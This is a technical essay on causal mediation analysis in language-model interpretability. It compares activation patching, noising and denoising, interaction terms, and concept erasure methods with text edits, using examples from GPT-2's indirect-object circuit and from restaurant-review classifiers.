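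The formula explains why small edits give nearly additive effects. If we halve both δ_M and δ_B where the curvature is roughly constant, INT falls to a quarter, while the PIE falls only to about half. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this reasoning to claim that the one-pronoun edit kept the interaction small on Winobias. I think the claim is probably right, but the formula fits the experiment only loosely. Vig and colleagues copied attention weights, which a head multiplies by vectors that belong to the bypass, and this happens inside the head, before the point where the bound starts.

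To check the formula, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the values of six heads in GPT-2 small from those on one text to those on the other. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected when δ_B stays fixed and the curvature doesn't change much.

They then ranked all the attention heads by average PIE and again by average TIE, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In one task, indirect-object identification, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". In another, the greater-than task, it reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32.

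| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two texts are in meaning. This explanation fits the two versions of the indirect-object task, which use the same model and differ only in how the names change. It fits the greater-than task less well. In that task, the other text is the same sentence with the last two digits of the first year replaced by "01". GPT-2 reads those two digits as one token, so even a one-token edit can produce very different rankings, and we can't tell whether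 δ_M and δ_B are small by counting changed words.

A low correlation also doesn't have to mean that the two rankings disagree about the important heads. Spearman's correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many heads with effects near zero, whose order matters little. To find out whether the rankings disagree at the top, we have to look at individual heads.

Some models have almost no interaction. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use its output to test methods for finding circuits because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where copying the mediator changed the output. Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream,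 and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the mediator with something else that the edit changed, for example by comparing two counts. A method that uses the PIE and the TIE interchangeably could therefore pass a test on these models and fail on a trained one.

### Individual heads in GPT-2 small

The disagreement extends to the top of the ranking. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a useful test because Wang and colleagues (2023) had already worked out the roles of its 26 heads, partly by removing whole groups of heads. Name movers copy the right name to the output. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name ("John" in the example). Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect the repetition and pass its position to the S-inhibition heads. Negative name movers push the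 output towards the wrong name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of texts. In this report's terms, the edited text is the normal sentence, which repeats a name, and the original text has three unrelated names in the same places. The output is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | TIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
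| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) is close to the case where either route suffices. Copying its state into the run with unrelated names raises the right name's lead by 2.575, more than any other head. But noising L9H9, which means giving it its value from the unrelated-names run during the normal run, lowers the lead by only 0.294. A researcher who used noising alone would rank eleven heads above it.

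L8H6 and L5H5 are close to the opposite case. Copying either head into the run on the text with unrelated names does almost nothing, because the other heads in the chain depend on repetition, which that text lacks. In the normal run, though, L8H6 has the largest TIE of all 144 heads and L5H5 the second largest.

L10H7 fits neither case. It lowers the right name's lead in both runs, though somewhat less in the normal one.

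Results for single pairs of texts can differ considerably from these averages. For 22 of the 26 heads, the PIE's standard deviation across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. L9H9's PIE varies less relative to its mean, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 (calculated from the published confidence interval).

### Sets of components

The interaction of one head measures how the head's effect depends on the rest of the model as a whole. To find out which other parts are responsible for that dependence, we have to change several components at once, as researchers also do when they test whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour.

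Take two heads, A and B, in the run on the edited text, and reset one or both to their values on the original text. Then

TIE(A and B) = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + xINT(A, B).

The last term, the cross-interaction (xINT), is the amount by which A's effect changes once B has been reset, and vice versa. If A and B are backups for each other, resetting only one leaves the output unchanged and resetting both lowers it by 1, so xINT is 1. If the output requires both, resetting either one lowers it by 1 and resetting the other as well lowers it no further, so xINT is −1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT because the effects here are measured as decreases in the output.

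For a larger set, the joint effect is the sum of the separate TIEs plus one cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole set. Each separate TIE splits into a PIE and an INT. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit. That is too many to report, so in practice researchers compute the interactions for a few pairs or treat a whole group as one component.

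Vaidyanathan and colleagues treated the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another. Resetting the circuit lowered the right name's lead by about 4.75, but resetting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is reset, a cross-interaction of −2.52. The usual test of a circuit resets everything outside it and checks how much of the behaviour survives. This test measures the 1.44 but not the 1.08, because it never resets the circuit.

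Pairs of heads also show why we can't infer a head's role from the sign of its INT. Four of the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues identified behave much like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. Three of them have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are reset, although one would expect backup heads to matter more after the reset. L10H2, another backup head, has an INT of only −0.07, but its TIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are reset.

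The pairs also suggest a second reason why the name movers look unimportant under noising. Other heads compensate when the name movers are reset, but L10H7 also stops opposing the right name. L10H7 normally lowers the right name's lead by 1.25, but raises it by 0.27 once the three name movers have been reset, a cross-interaction of about 1.5. Because this term is symmetric, resetting the name movers would lower the lead by about 1.5 more if L10H7 had already been reset.

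Cross-interactions also matter outside the indirect-object task. In the greater-than task, resetting the feed-forward block in layer 1 (counting from 0) to its average over the "01" texts lowers the score by 0.374, and doing the same to the block in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Resetting both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891.

### Reporting one effect, both, or the interaction

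The simplest policy is to report one indirect effect and say which one. This is fine when the question calls for that effect, but risky for finding the parts of a model that matter. Most published rankings use the TIE. On the indirect-object task, the TIE ranks the four name-mover-like backup heads between 15 and 128, while the PIE ranks them between 4 and 12. The PIE misses other heads. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by TIE, but the PIE ranks them between 19 and 139, with only L5H5 in the top 26.

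Reporting both effects takes one extra pass per mediator. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the comparison to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for the circuit once by noising and once by denoising. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to what they call an ADDER gate, where the contributions add. They report that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that the task requires.

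Their analysis also explains why searching by noising alone gives an incomplete circuit. A greedy search removes one connection at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. In an OR gate, it can remove the first connection without changing the output. The second connection then becomes necessary, so the search keeps only that one. Methods that estimate effects from gradients find neither connection. For y = m + b − mb, the slope with respect to m is 1 − b, which is zero in the clean run, where b = 1.

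The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, some connections in ADDER gates will appear in only one of the results, and the sorting will misclassify them as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues introduce a score to detect this. A harder problem is that the gates describe components that help, whereas L10H7 does harm, to a degree that depends on which other heads are active.

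Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise treating the interaction as a finding in its own right. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who make the same case for medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. High doses of radiation permanently damage the gonads, which causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the whole effect is a PIE. The distinction matters for treatment, because removing the cause after the damage has begun can still prevent the cancer but not the infertility.

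I think the interaction is worth reporting, since anyone who has both indirect effects can get it by subtraction. A large value indicates that the result depends on what else is in the text, and researchers can use it to choose which heads to test in combination. It is much weaker evidence about what a head does. Researchers could interpret the interactions in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already established the heads' roles, and even there the sign of the interaction didn't show which backup heads stand in for the name movers.

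The interaction also depends on the pair of texts as well as the model. If we swap the names instead of replacing them all, the interaction in GPT-2 small nearly vanishes and the two rankings almost match. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 in both rankings, including L5H5, which had the second-largest TIE when all the names were replaced. A small interaction can therefore mean that the texts were too similar to show what a head does.

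## When the two estimates should agree

A faithful text edit gives the total effect (TE) of a concept, and copying a hidden state from the edited run into the original run gives the pure indirect effect (PIE). When we subtract one from the other, the original output y(x) cancels:

TE − PIE = [y(x') − y(x)] − [y(x, M(x')) − y(x)] = y(x') − y(x, M(x')) = TDE.

The gap between the two estimates is the total direct effect (TDE), so they agree exactly when the TDE is zero. This holds for any model because the derivation uses only the definitions.

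We can also write y(x') as y(x', M(x')), an equality that *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026), a statistics paper, calls the composition relation. The gap then becomes y(x', M(x')) − y(x, M(x')), the difference between two runs with the same mediator value and different texts. This is the effect of the rest of the edit when the mediator is held at its edited value. In the toy model y = m + 2b + 3mb, it is 6 − 1 = 5.

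Feder and colleagues present changing a representation as a substitute for an edit that is hard to write. For a given state, edit and output measure, the effect of copying the state exactly differs from the effect of the edit by the TDE, so the substitute is perfect only when the TDE is zero.

If a researcher instead resets the hidden state in the edited run, the experiment measures the total indirect effect (TIE). The TIE equals the TE only when the pure direct effect (PDE), which is TE − TIE, is zero. In the toy model, the PDE is 2, so the two estimates differ. A hidden-state intervention can therefore agree with the text edit in one direction but not the other. In y = mb, for example, the TIE and the TE are both 1, but the PIE is 0.

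### Edit error and state error

In practice, the editor may write a text x\* that differs from the ideal edit x', and the researcher may insert a state m\* that she computed instead of copying. The text-edit estimate is then y(x\*) − y(x), and the hidden-state estimate is y(x, m\*) − y(x). To split the difference between them, we add and subtract y(x') and y(x, M(x')):

y(x\*) − y(x, m\*) = [y(x\*) − y(x')] + [y(x') − y(x, M(x'))] + [y(x, M(x')) − y(x, m\*)]

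gap = edit error + TDE + state error.

This follows by algebra from the definitions and is not a published theorem. Edit error is the output on the text we have minus the output on the text we wanted. State error is the output with the right state minus the output with the inserted state. Both errors measure differences in output, so a clumsy edit has no edit error if the clumsiness doesn't change the model's output.

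Suppose that in the toy model the editor also made the text longer, and the extra length adds 0.5 to the output, so y(x\*) is 6.5. Suppose also that the computed state is 0.8 when it should be 1, so y(x, m\*) is 0.8. The gap between the two outputs is 5.7, of which 0.5 comes from the extra length, 5 from the TDE and 0.2 from the error in the state.

The errors can also hide the TDE. With a perfect edit and an inserted state of m\* = 6, the state error is −5 and cancels the TDE, so the output on the original text is 6, the same as on the edited text. Yet neither text in the example produces a state of 6. A method that adjusts the inserted state until the output matches that of the text edit can choose such a state.

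If the researcher copies the state from the same imperfect text that gives the text-edit estimate, we can take that text as x'. Both errors are then zero, and the gap is the TDE of the edit as written. So a poor edit doesn't by itself make the two estimates disagree. For example, a state copied from the "man" run may reflect the loss of an occupation as well as the change of gender, so close agreement between the estimates wouldn't be evidence that either measures gender alone.

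### Assumptions and counterexamples

The two estimates should agree if all of these are true:

1. The mediator is a separating set, or the edit leaves its bypass unchanged, or the output doesn't depend on what changes in the bypass.
2. If the mediator is a subspace, the edit leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, or the output doesn't depend on the rest.
3. The inserted state equals the state that the edited text produces.
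4. Both methods change the same concept between the same two values.
5. Both use the same output measure and the same texts.

A separating set is a set of hidden states through which every path from input to output passes. Once we fix its value, changing the text no longer changes the output, so y(x, M(x')) equals y(x', M(x')) and the TDE is zero. The residual vector at "nurse" after the fifth layer is not a separating set, because it misses whatever attention heads in the first five layers have already copied to later positions.

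Intervening on a mediator that leaves some paths open can still give the total effect if nothing changes along those paths. In the notation used for the interaction, the edited output is Ψ(z₀ + δ_M + δ_B) and the mixed run gives Ψ(z₀ + δ_M), so they are equal when the bypass's change, δ_B, is zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same substitution to prove that the interaction is then zero.

In the addition example, whether the two estimates agree depends on the edit. Copying the stored sum S from "1 + 7 + 6 =" into "2 + 3 + 4 =" gave 12, while the edited text gave 14. If the edited text is "1 + 7 + 4 =" instead, the last number stays at 4 and both give 12. The first two numbers still differ from the original, but the algorithm doesn't use them after computing S.

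The bypass can affect the output at some values of the mediator and not at others. If y = mb, where m is the mediator and b is the bypass, changing b has no effect on y when m is 0 but does when m is 1. The PIE equals the total effect only if the bypass makes no difference when the mediator has its edited value.

#### The rest of the vector

When the mediator is a subspace, the rest of the vector belongs to the bypass. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out what follows. Suppose that the output is linear in a state h, with y = w·h, and that the edit changes h by Δ. Copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Copying only the component along a direction v of length 1 changes it by

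(w·v)(v·Δ).

The two estimates are equal if v points along Δ, because the edit then leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. They are also equal if v points along w, because the output then doesn't depend on the rest of the vector.

Copying a direction between Δ and w can change the output more than copying the whole state. In their example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Copying the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and copying the direction at right angles to that one changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it moves the second entry, which the edit doesn't change, by 0.354. If the whole state is a separating set, the total effect is 1, and the TDE for the halfway direction is −0.207.

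For two directions at an angle θ, the largest possible effect of one direction is (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times the effect of the whole state. At 45° this is 1.207, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on pairs of movie reviews with opposite sentiment. For their angle, which is about 79°, the formula gives a maximum of 3.14 times the total effect.

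They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction so that copying along it makes the model give the edited text's answer. With the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for that answer, the effect of copying along the trained direction was 3.0 times the total effect. Across fourteen models and many tasks, training with an objective that aimed at the total effect brought the directions' effects from far above the total effect to close to it. Agreement with a text edit is therefore weak evidence about a learned direction if the training rewarded that agreement.

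#### The inserted state

A computed state can pass a test for the concept and still differ from the state that the edited text produces. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) builds states that every linear classifier trained on the original states will assign to the chosen class. This requirement does not constrain any properties of the states that such classifiers don't use.

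Suppose a state has two entries, one for gender and one for how unusual the text is, and that changing a pronoun moves the state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0.5). A computed state of (1, 0) has the right gender, but the two estimates will disagree if the output depends on the second entry. The disagreement is state error (the computed state is wrong) if the ideal edit also makes the text more unusual, and edit error (the edited text is wrong) if it doesn't.

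#### The concept and its values

Removing a concept is a different change from switching its value. If a state m stores gender as −1 or 1 and the output is y = m², switching m from −1 to 1 leaves y unchanged, while erasing gender by setting m to 0 lowers y by 1.

Lemberger and Saillenfest trained a classifier to predict star ratings and ran it on human-edited restaurant reviews from CEBaB. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.83 stars on average, and changing it from negative to unmentioned raised it by 0.93. So a researcher who removes the negative opinion from a hidden state and compares the result with the negative-to-positive edit could get estimates that differ by about 0.9 stars, even if the edit and the intervention were both perfect.

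Two methods can also change different things when both are described as changing the same concept. *CausaLM* (2020) considers texts about political figures, where the figure may correlate with the author's choice of adjectives. A counterfactual text changes the adjectives and keeps the figure. If a researcher instead computes a hidden state by averaging over texts with different adjectives, many of those texts may be about a different figure, so the state may also reflect the change of figure.

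#### The output measure and the texts

The two estimates can agree on one output measure but not on another. Suppose that copying a state into the "nurse" run gave "he" 21% and "she" 1.6%, against 31.5% and 2.4% in the "man" run. The ratio of "he" to "she" would be the same in both, so the TDE would be zero for the ratio but 10.5 percentage points for the probability of "he". Copying a separating set reproduces the probability of every next token, so comparing the whole distribution is a stricter test than comparing one ratio.

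Averaging can also cause errors, because there are two ways to average the PIE's share of the total effect. Suppose two texts have total effects of 1 and 9 and PIEs of 1 and 3. Their shares are 100% and 33%, which average 67%, but the average PIE divided by the average total effect is 40%. Tanyel and Ayvaz report effects in the second way.

The two methods may also unintentionally use different texts. Copying hidden states position by position requires both texts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, but editing text does not. If a researcher drops pairs of unequal length only from the hidden-state calculation, the two averages can differ even if the estimates agree on every shared pair.

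### Separating sets in a decoder

The architecture determines which hidden states separate input from output. GPT-2 and most current language models are decoders, in which no position attends to later ones. The table assumes that the edit replaces one token with another, so both texts have the same number of tokens, and that the output is a next-token prediction.

| Hidden state copied | Gives the total effect? | What could bypass it |
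|---|---|---|
| Input embedding of the edited token | Always | Other embeddings, which are the same in both runs |
| Residual vectors at all positions after one layer | Always | Nothing |
| Residual vectors from the edited token onwards after one layer | Always | Earlier positions, which are the same in both runs |
| Residual vector at the final position after the last layer | Always | Nothing |
| Residual vector at the edited token after a middle layer | Usually not | Later positions that have already read the original token |
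| Residual vector at the final position after a middle layer | Usually not | Other positions that later heads will read |
| Output of one attention head | Usually not | The residual stream and the other heads |

The embedding of the edited token works as a separating set for this edit because it is the only place where the two inputs differ. It is not strictly a separating set, since the other tokens also have paths to the output. If the edit changes several tokens, the researcher has to copy all their embeddings.

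Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the vectors at every position in one layer gives exactly the total effect, because later layers compute the output from those vectors and from things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights, position numbers and attention mask. The proof requires texts of equal length with matching positions and padding, and a model where each layer reads only the vectors from the layer before. A translation model with a separate encoder does not meet the last requirement, because every decoder layer also reads the encoder's output.

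The two estimates should agree when the intervention replaces the hidden state at the final position after the last layer, even if the texts differ in length. The model computes its scores from that vector alone, using a normalisation step and a matrix (some models also cap the scores).

The last layer's vector at the prompt's final token is no longer a separating set when the output is longer than one token. In the Winobias experiment, Vig and colleagues scored continuations such as "was screaming", which follow a pronoun. To score "screaming", the model also processes "was", and the attention heads at that position read states from earlier layers at all the previous positions. Copying the last layer's vector at the pronoun from the edited text would therefore give "was" the probability it has after that text, but the original text would still influence the probability of "screaming". Copying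 the pronoun's embedding would still give the total effect.

Copying the hidden state at a single position in a middle layer usually leaves other paths from the input to the answer unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz's movie reviews differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the state at either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the state at the other word still came from the original review.

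Open routes can also make the PIE too large. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at both the adjective and verb positions gave a PIE of 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The TDE was therefore about −20% and −22% of the total effect. Letting the remaining positions change too would have brought the output back towards its value on the edited review. Pythia-410m was the only one of the seven models in this test to exceed 100%.

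A separating set can span several layers. McGrath and colleagues note that information moves between positions only through attention heads. If the edited word comes before the final position, the outputs of all heads at the final position, in every layer, form such a set, and copying them from the edited run gives the total effect. The final token's embedding is the same in both runs, so with the head outputs copied, the feed-forward blocks at that position produce the same results as in the edited run.

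The attention heads in the Winobias experiment did not meet this condition. Vig and colleagues copied only the heads' attention weights, and the edited pronoun was the final word, so its embedding could reach the output without passing through any head. They suggest that a direct effect remained because the representation of "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions.

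### Guaranteed agreement locates nothing

Copying a whole layer gives 100% of the total effect at every layer. The same would be true of an untrained network, or of any other edit with matching positions, such as replacing "nurse" with "table". The result follows from the network's architecture, so it can't show where, or whether, a model represents gender.

To locate a concept, a researcher has to copy something small enough to leave other routes open. A match with the text edit then carries information, because the architecture did not guarantee it. If a single position at layer 6 gives 95% of the total effect and the same position at layer 9 gives 20%, something about the first state distinguishes it from the second. (It may be that heads between the two layers moved the information elsewhere.)

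Separating sets are still useful for checking the experiment. If copying a whole layer fails to reproduce the edited output, apart from small rounding differences, the code is wrong or the positions don't match. Separating sets also help test computed states. The TDE at a separating set is zero, so any gap between the effects of a computed state and a text edit must come from edit error or state error. Lemberger and Saillenfest's experiments have this form because their classifier receives only a single vector for the whole text.

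The two estimates are guaranteed to agree only when the complete state is copied. Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss a sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues trained in 2024 and copied at every position of a layer. At the best layer, copying this direction produced 109.8% of the total effect, while copying the complete vectors produced exactly 100%. The vectors' remaining components must therefore have a combined effect of −9.8% of the total when they change after the sentiment direction.

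### Agreement by cancellation

If the two estimates are equal at any other site, the TDE is zero for that measure and those texts. The bypass may still be active, because effects along it can cancel out.

In the three models below, the edit changes the mediator m and two bypass states, p and q, from 0 to 1. The total effect and the PIE are both 1 in every model.

| Run | y = m | y = m + p − mp | y = m + p − q |
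|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original text, m from the edited run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited text, m from the original run | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original text, p from the edited run, q held at its original value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bypass is inactive only in y = m. In the either-route case, y = m + p − mp, the interaction of −1 cancels the PDE of 1. The mirror run shows this because the output stays at 1. If the output had returned to its original value in that run, the PDE would also have been zero. Together, a PDE of zero and a TDE of zero rule out an interaction between the mediator and the bypass as a whole.

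The mirror run doesn't reveal the problem in y = m + p − q, where the two parts of the bypass oppose each other. To find it, we have to change one part without the other. This pattern could come from what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, in which one component writes a value and a later one subtracts it. If q responds to p in this way, copying only p also changes q, and the output stays at 0. The last run in the table therefore holds q fixed.

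Path patching can run such tests in a real model. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ordinary patching lets a change affect every later component, so it can't distinguish a direct connection between two components from one that goes through a third. Path patching lets the change reach only a chosen target. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, uses path patching to measure a head's direct effect on the final scores. The method replaces the head's output with its output on another text and freezes all the other heads at their original values, so they can't compensate.

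A different edit may also break the cancellation. If an edit changes m and p but leaves q at 0, y = m + p − q goes from 0 to 2 while the PIE is still 1. Testing several kinds of edit often takes less compute than testing every combination of bypass states, since a bypass with 20 parts has more than a million subsets.

Differences between the two estimates can also cancel across texts. Suppose one text has a total effect of 3 and a PIE of 1, and another has a total effect of 1 and a PIE of 3. Both averages are 2, although the estimates differ by 2 on each text. Researchers can detect this without extra runs by comparing the estimates text by text and reporting the average absolute difference alongside the two averages.

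## Erased and constructed hidden states compared with text edits

An interchange intervention requires an edited text, because the inserted state comes from the model's run on that text. Many hidden-state methods instead compute a state m\* from the original state. Their estimate is y(x, m\*) − y(x), and what it measures depends on how they compute m\*.

| Method | What it does | What it compares |
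|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Removes the part of the state from which a linear classifier could read the concept | A readable concept with an unreadable one |
| CausaLM | Retrains the network that produces the state | Two networks, one of them trained to ignore the concept |
| Counterfactual representation | Replaces the concept's part of the state with one typical of another value | Two values of the concept |
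| Steering | Adds a fixed vector to the state | The original state with a push of chosen length |

### Erasure by projection

A concept is linearly unreadable if no linear classifier can predict it from the state more accurately than by always making the same guess. For a concept with two values, this happens exactly when the two groups of texts have the same average state. Suppose texts about women have an average state of (1, 4) and texts about men have an average of (3, 4). The averages differ only in the first entry, so setting that entry to the same constant for every text erases gender.

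A projection removes the directions along which the averages differ. Lemberger and Saillenfest explain that a concept with k values takes up at most k − 1 directions, so erasing a two-valued concept from BERT's 768-dimensional state removes one dimension.

Iterative nullspace projection, an older procedure, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until new classifiers fail. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) applies this projection to a model's hidden states and measures how much the model's predictions change. LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula to compute the projection that removes the concept while changing the states least on average.

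When we remove a component from a hidden state, we have to choose a value to replace it. If the component is 4 for women and 6 for men, setting it to 0 gives every text a value well outside the usual range, while setting it to 5 gives every text a value halfway between the groups. Neither value reveals gender, but the model's output may differ considerably between the two.

Neither choice corresponds to an obvious text edit. A review can simply not mention the service, but a biography in ordinary English usually contains "he" or "she". Toker and colleagues call erasure ill-defined for changes such as swapping one gender for another, and test LEACE only on medical posts, where a symptom can be absent.

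### Retraining the encoder to forget

*CausaLM* intervenes on the encoder, the part of a classifier that turns a text into a vector. It takes a trained BERT and continues training it on BERT's original two tasks, which are filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. It also adds two small classifiers. One tries to detect the concept under study, and training changes the encoder so that this classifier fails. The other detects a control concept, and training changes the encoder so that this one succeeds. The encoder's loss is

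loss = masked-word loss + next-sentence loss + control loss − λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how strongly the training pushes the encoder to forget.

In a study of adjectives in political commentary, for example, the first classifier predicts whether a masked word was an adjective, and the second predicts which politician is being described. Without the second, the encoder might also lose information about the politician, because writers choose adjectives according to whom they are describing.

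One classifier then uses the original encoder and another uses the altered one. The effect of the concept on a text is the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If the first gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.6. (This is twice the total variation distance, so the figures need halving before we compare them with distances on that scale.)

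The altered encoder should lead to the same prediction for a text and its edited version. Many encoders meet this condition but differ greatly in what else they changed, and each would give its own estimate. The classifier on top is also retrained, so it can learn to use substitutes for the removed information. Suppose a hiring classifier relies on pronouns. If the altered encoder no longer represents gender, the new classifier might learn to rely on hobbies and make the same predictions. The estimated effect of gender would then be zero, although the original classifier uses pronouns.

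Training a third encoder for just as long without the forgetting term would show how much of the difference comes from the retraining itself.

*CausaLM* compares its estimates with text edits in three of its four case studies. For adjectives, a program deletes every adjective, so that "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table". For gender and race, the texts come from templates, which makes them easy to edit. The fourth case study concerns the topic of a review, which no program could delete while leaving grammatical sentences. The comparison also includes iterative nullspace projection, which tended to overestimate effects. *CausaLM* attributes this to the fact that projection does not preserve correlated concepts.

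The adjective comparison is the most direct of the three because deletion and forgetting both remove something, whereas a gender edit replaces one gender with the other.

### Writing in another value

Lemberger and Saillenfest construct a state for a specific new value of the concept. They first divide the state h into the part inside the concept's directions, h∥, and everything else, h⊥. For each value z of the concept, they then fit a linear regression that predicts h∥ from h⊥, using only texts with that value. To change a text's value to z', they keep h⊥ and replace h∥ with the prediction

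h\*∥ = W(z') h⊥ + b(z'),

where the matrix W(z') and the vector b(z') come from the regression for z'. The method needs texts labelled with the concept, but no edited texts.

They show that h\* is the average of Pearl's counterfactual states if the states within each group follow a normal distribution and the concept has no influence on h⊥. The second condition is a strong assumption about edits. Projection guarantees that the groups have the same average h⊥, but an edit could still change h⊥ in opposite directions in different texts.

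The regression also discards the difference between the original h∥ and its predicted value. Suppose the regression predicts 0 for a text about a woman and the actual value is 0.3. The constructed state for a man starts from the prediction for men, so the 0.3 difference is lost. Adding as much random variation as real states show didn't significantly improve the results.

### Both estimates on synthetic texts

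Lemberger and Saillenfest built EEEC+, a dataset of 40,000 two-sentence texts made from templates, to compute both estimates on one classifier. One edit replaces "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" with "Hugh found him in an amazing situation". BERT turns each text into a single vector, and a logistic regression predicts one of five moods from that vector.

The classifier was trained either on balanced texts, where mood was unrelated to gender and race, or on texts where mood was correlated with one of them. In the gender version, 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others were about women. The race version used the same percentages for texts about Black Americans. The test texts were always balanced.

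All the figures below are total variation distances averaged over texts, so they have no sign.

| Concept and training | Text edit's effect | Constructed state's effect | Distance between the two resulting predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.158 |
| Gender, correlated | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Race, correlated | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

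With correlated training, the constructed state does not reproduce the text edit, although the two effects are similar in size. For gender, the constructed state's prediction is on average 0.237 away from the edited text's prediction, while the original text's prediction is 0.225 away, a distance that is by definition the text edit's effect. Leaving the state unchanged would therefore have approximated the edit slightly better. The same is true for race, where the distance is 0.228 for the constructed state and 0.192 for the original text. With balanced training, the two distances are almost equal.

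Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a few poorly constructed states distort the average. They rank the texts by how closely the two predictions agree, then correlate the two effects in larger and larger subsets, starting with the texts where the predictions agree most closely. For gender with correlated training, the correlation stays above 0.75 until the subset contains 66% of the texts, and above 0.5 until it contains 91%.

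This is weak evidence, because the ranking largely guarantees the result. By the triangle inequality, the two effects on a text can't differ by more than the distance between the two predictions. If we select texts where this distance is small, the effects have to be similar, whatever method produced the states. The ranking also requires the edited text's prediction, so a researcher without edited texts couldn't work out which constructed states to trust.

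The balanced results are harder to interpret because the text edit moves the prediction by about 0.16, even though gender did not help predict mood during training. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" may change BERT's vector in many ways that have little to do with gender. A signed average, such as the mean change in the probability of joy when the edit changes a woman to a man, would show whether the resulting shifts cancel out. Replacing "Heidi" with "Claire" would be another test. If that also moved the prediction by about 0.16, the text edit's effect would mostly reflect sensitivity to names, and 0.013 might be the better estimate of gender's effect.

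### Both estimates on restaurant reviews

The second comparison uses CEBaB's reviews and their human edits. Lemberger and Saillenfest trained BERT to predict star ratings, then froze it and fitted a logistic regression to its output vector. The effects are signed average changes in predicted stars.

The table adds two other estimates from the paper. For the erased states, the concept's directions were found using only positive and negative reviews, then removed to represent "not mentioned". The matched review is a different real review to which a classifier assigns the aspect labels that the edited review should have.

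| Change | Text edit | Constructed state | Erased state | Matched review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, negative to positive | 1.83 | 2.15 | | 1.87 |
| Service, negative to positive | 1.36 | 2.02 | | 1.46 |
| Ambiance, negative to positive | 1.24 | 1.73 | | 1.33 |
| Noise, negative to positive | 0.73 | 0.53 | | 0.81 |
| Food, negative to not mentioned | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
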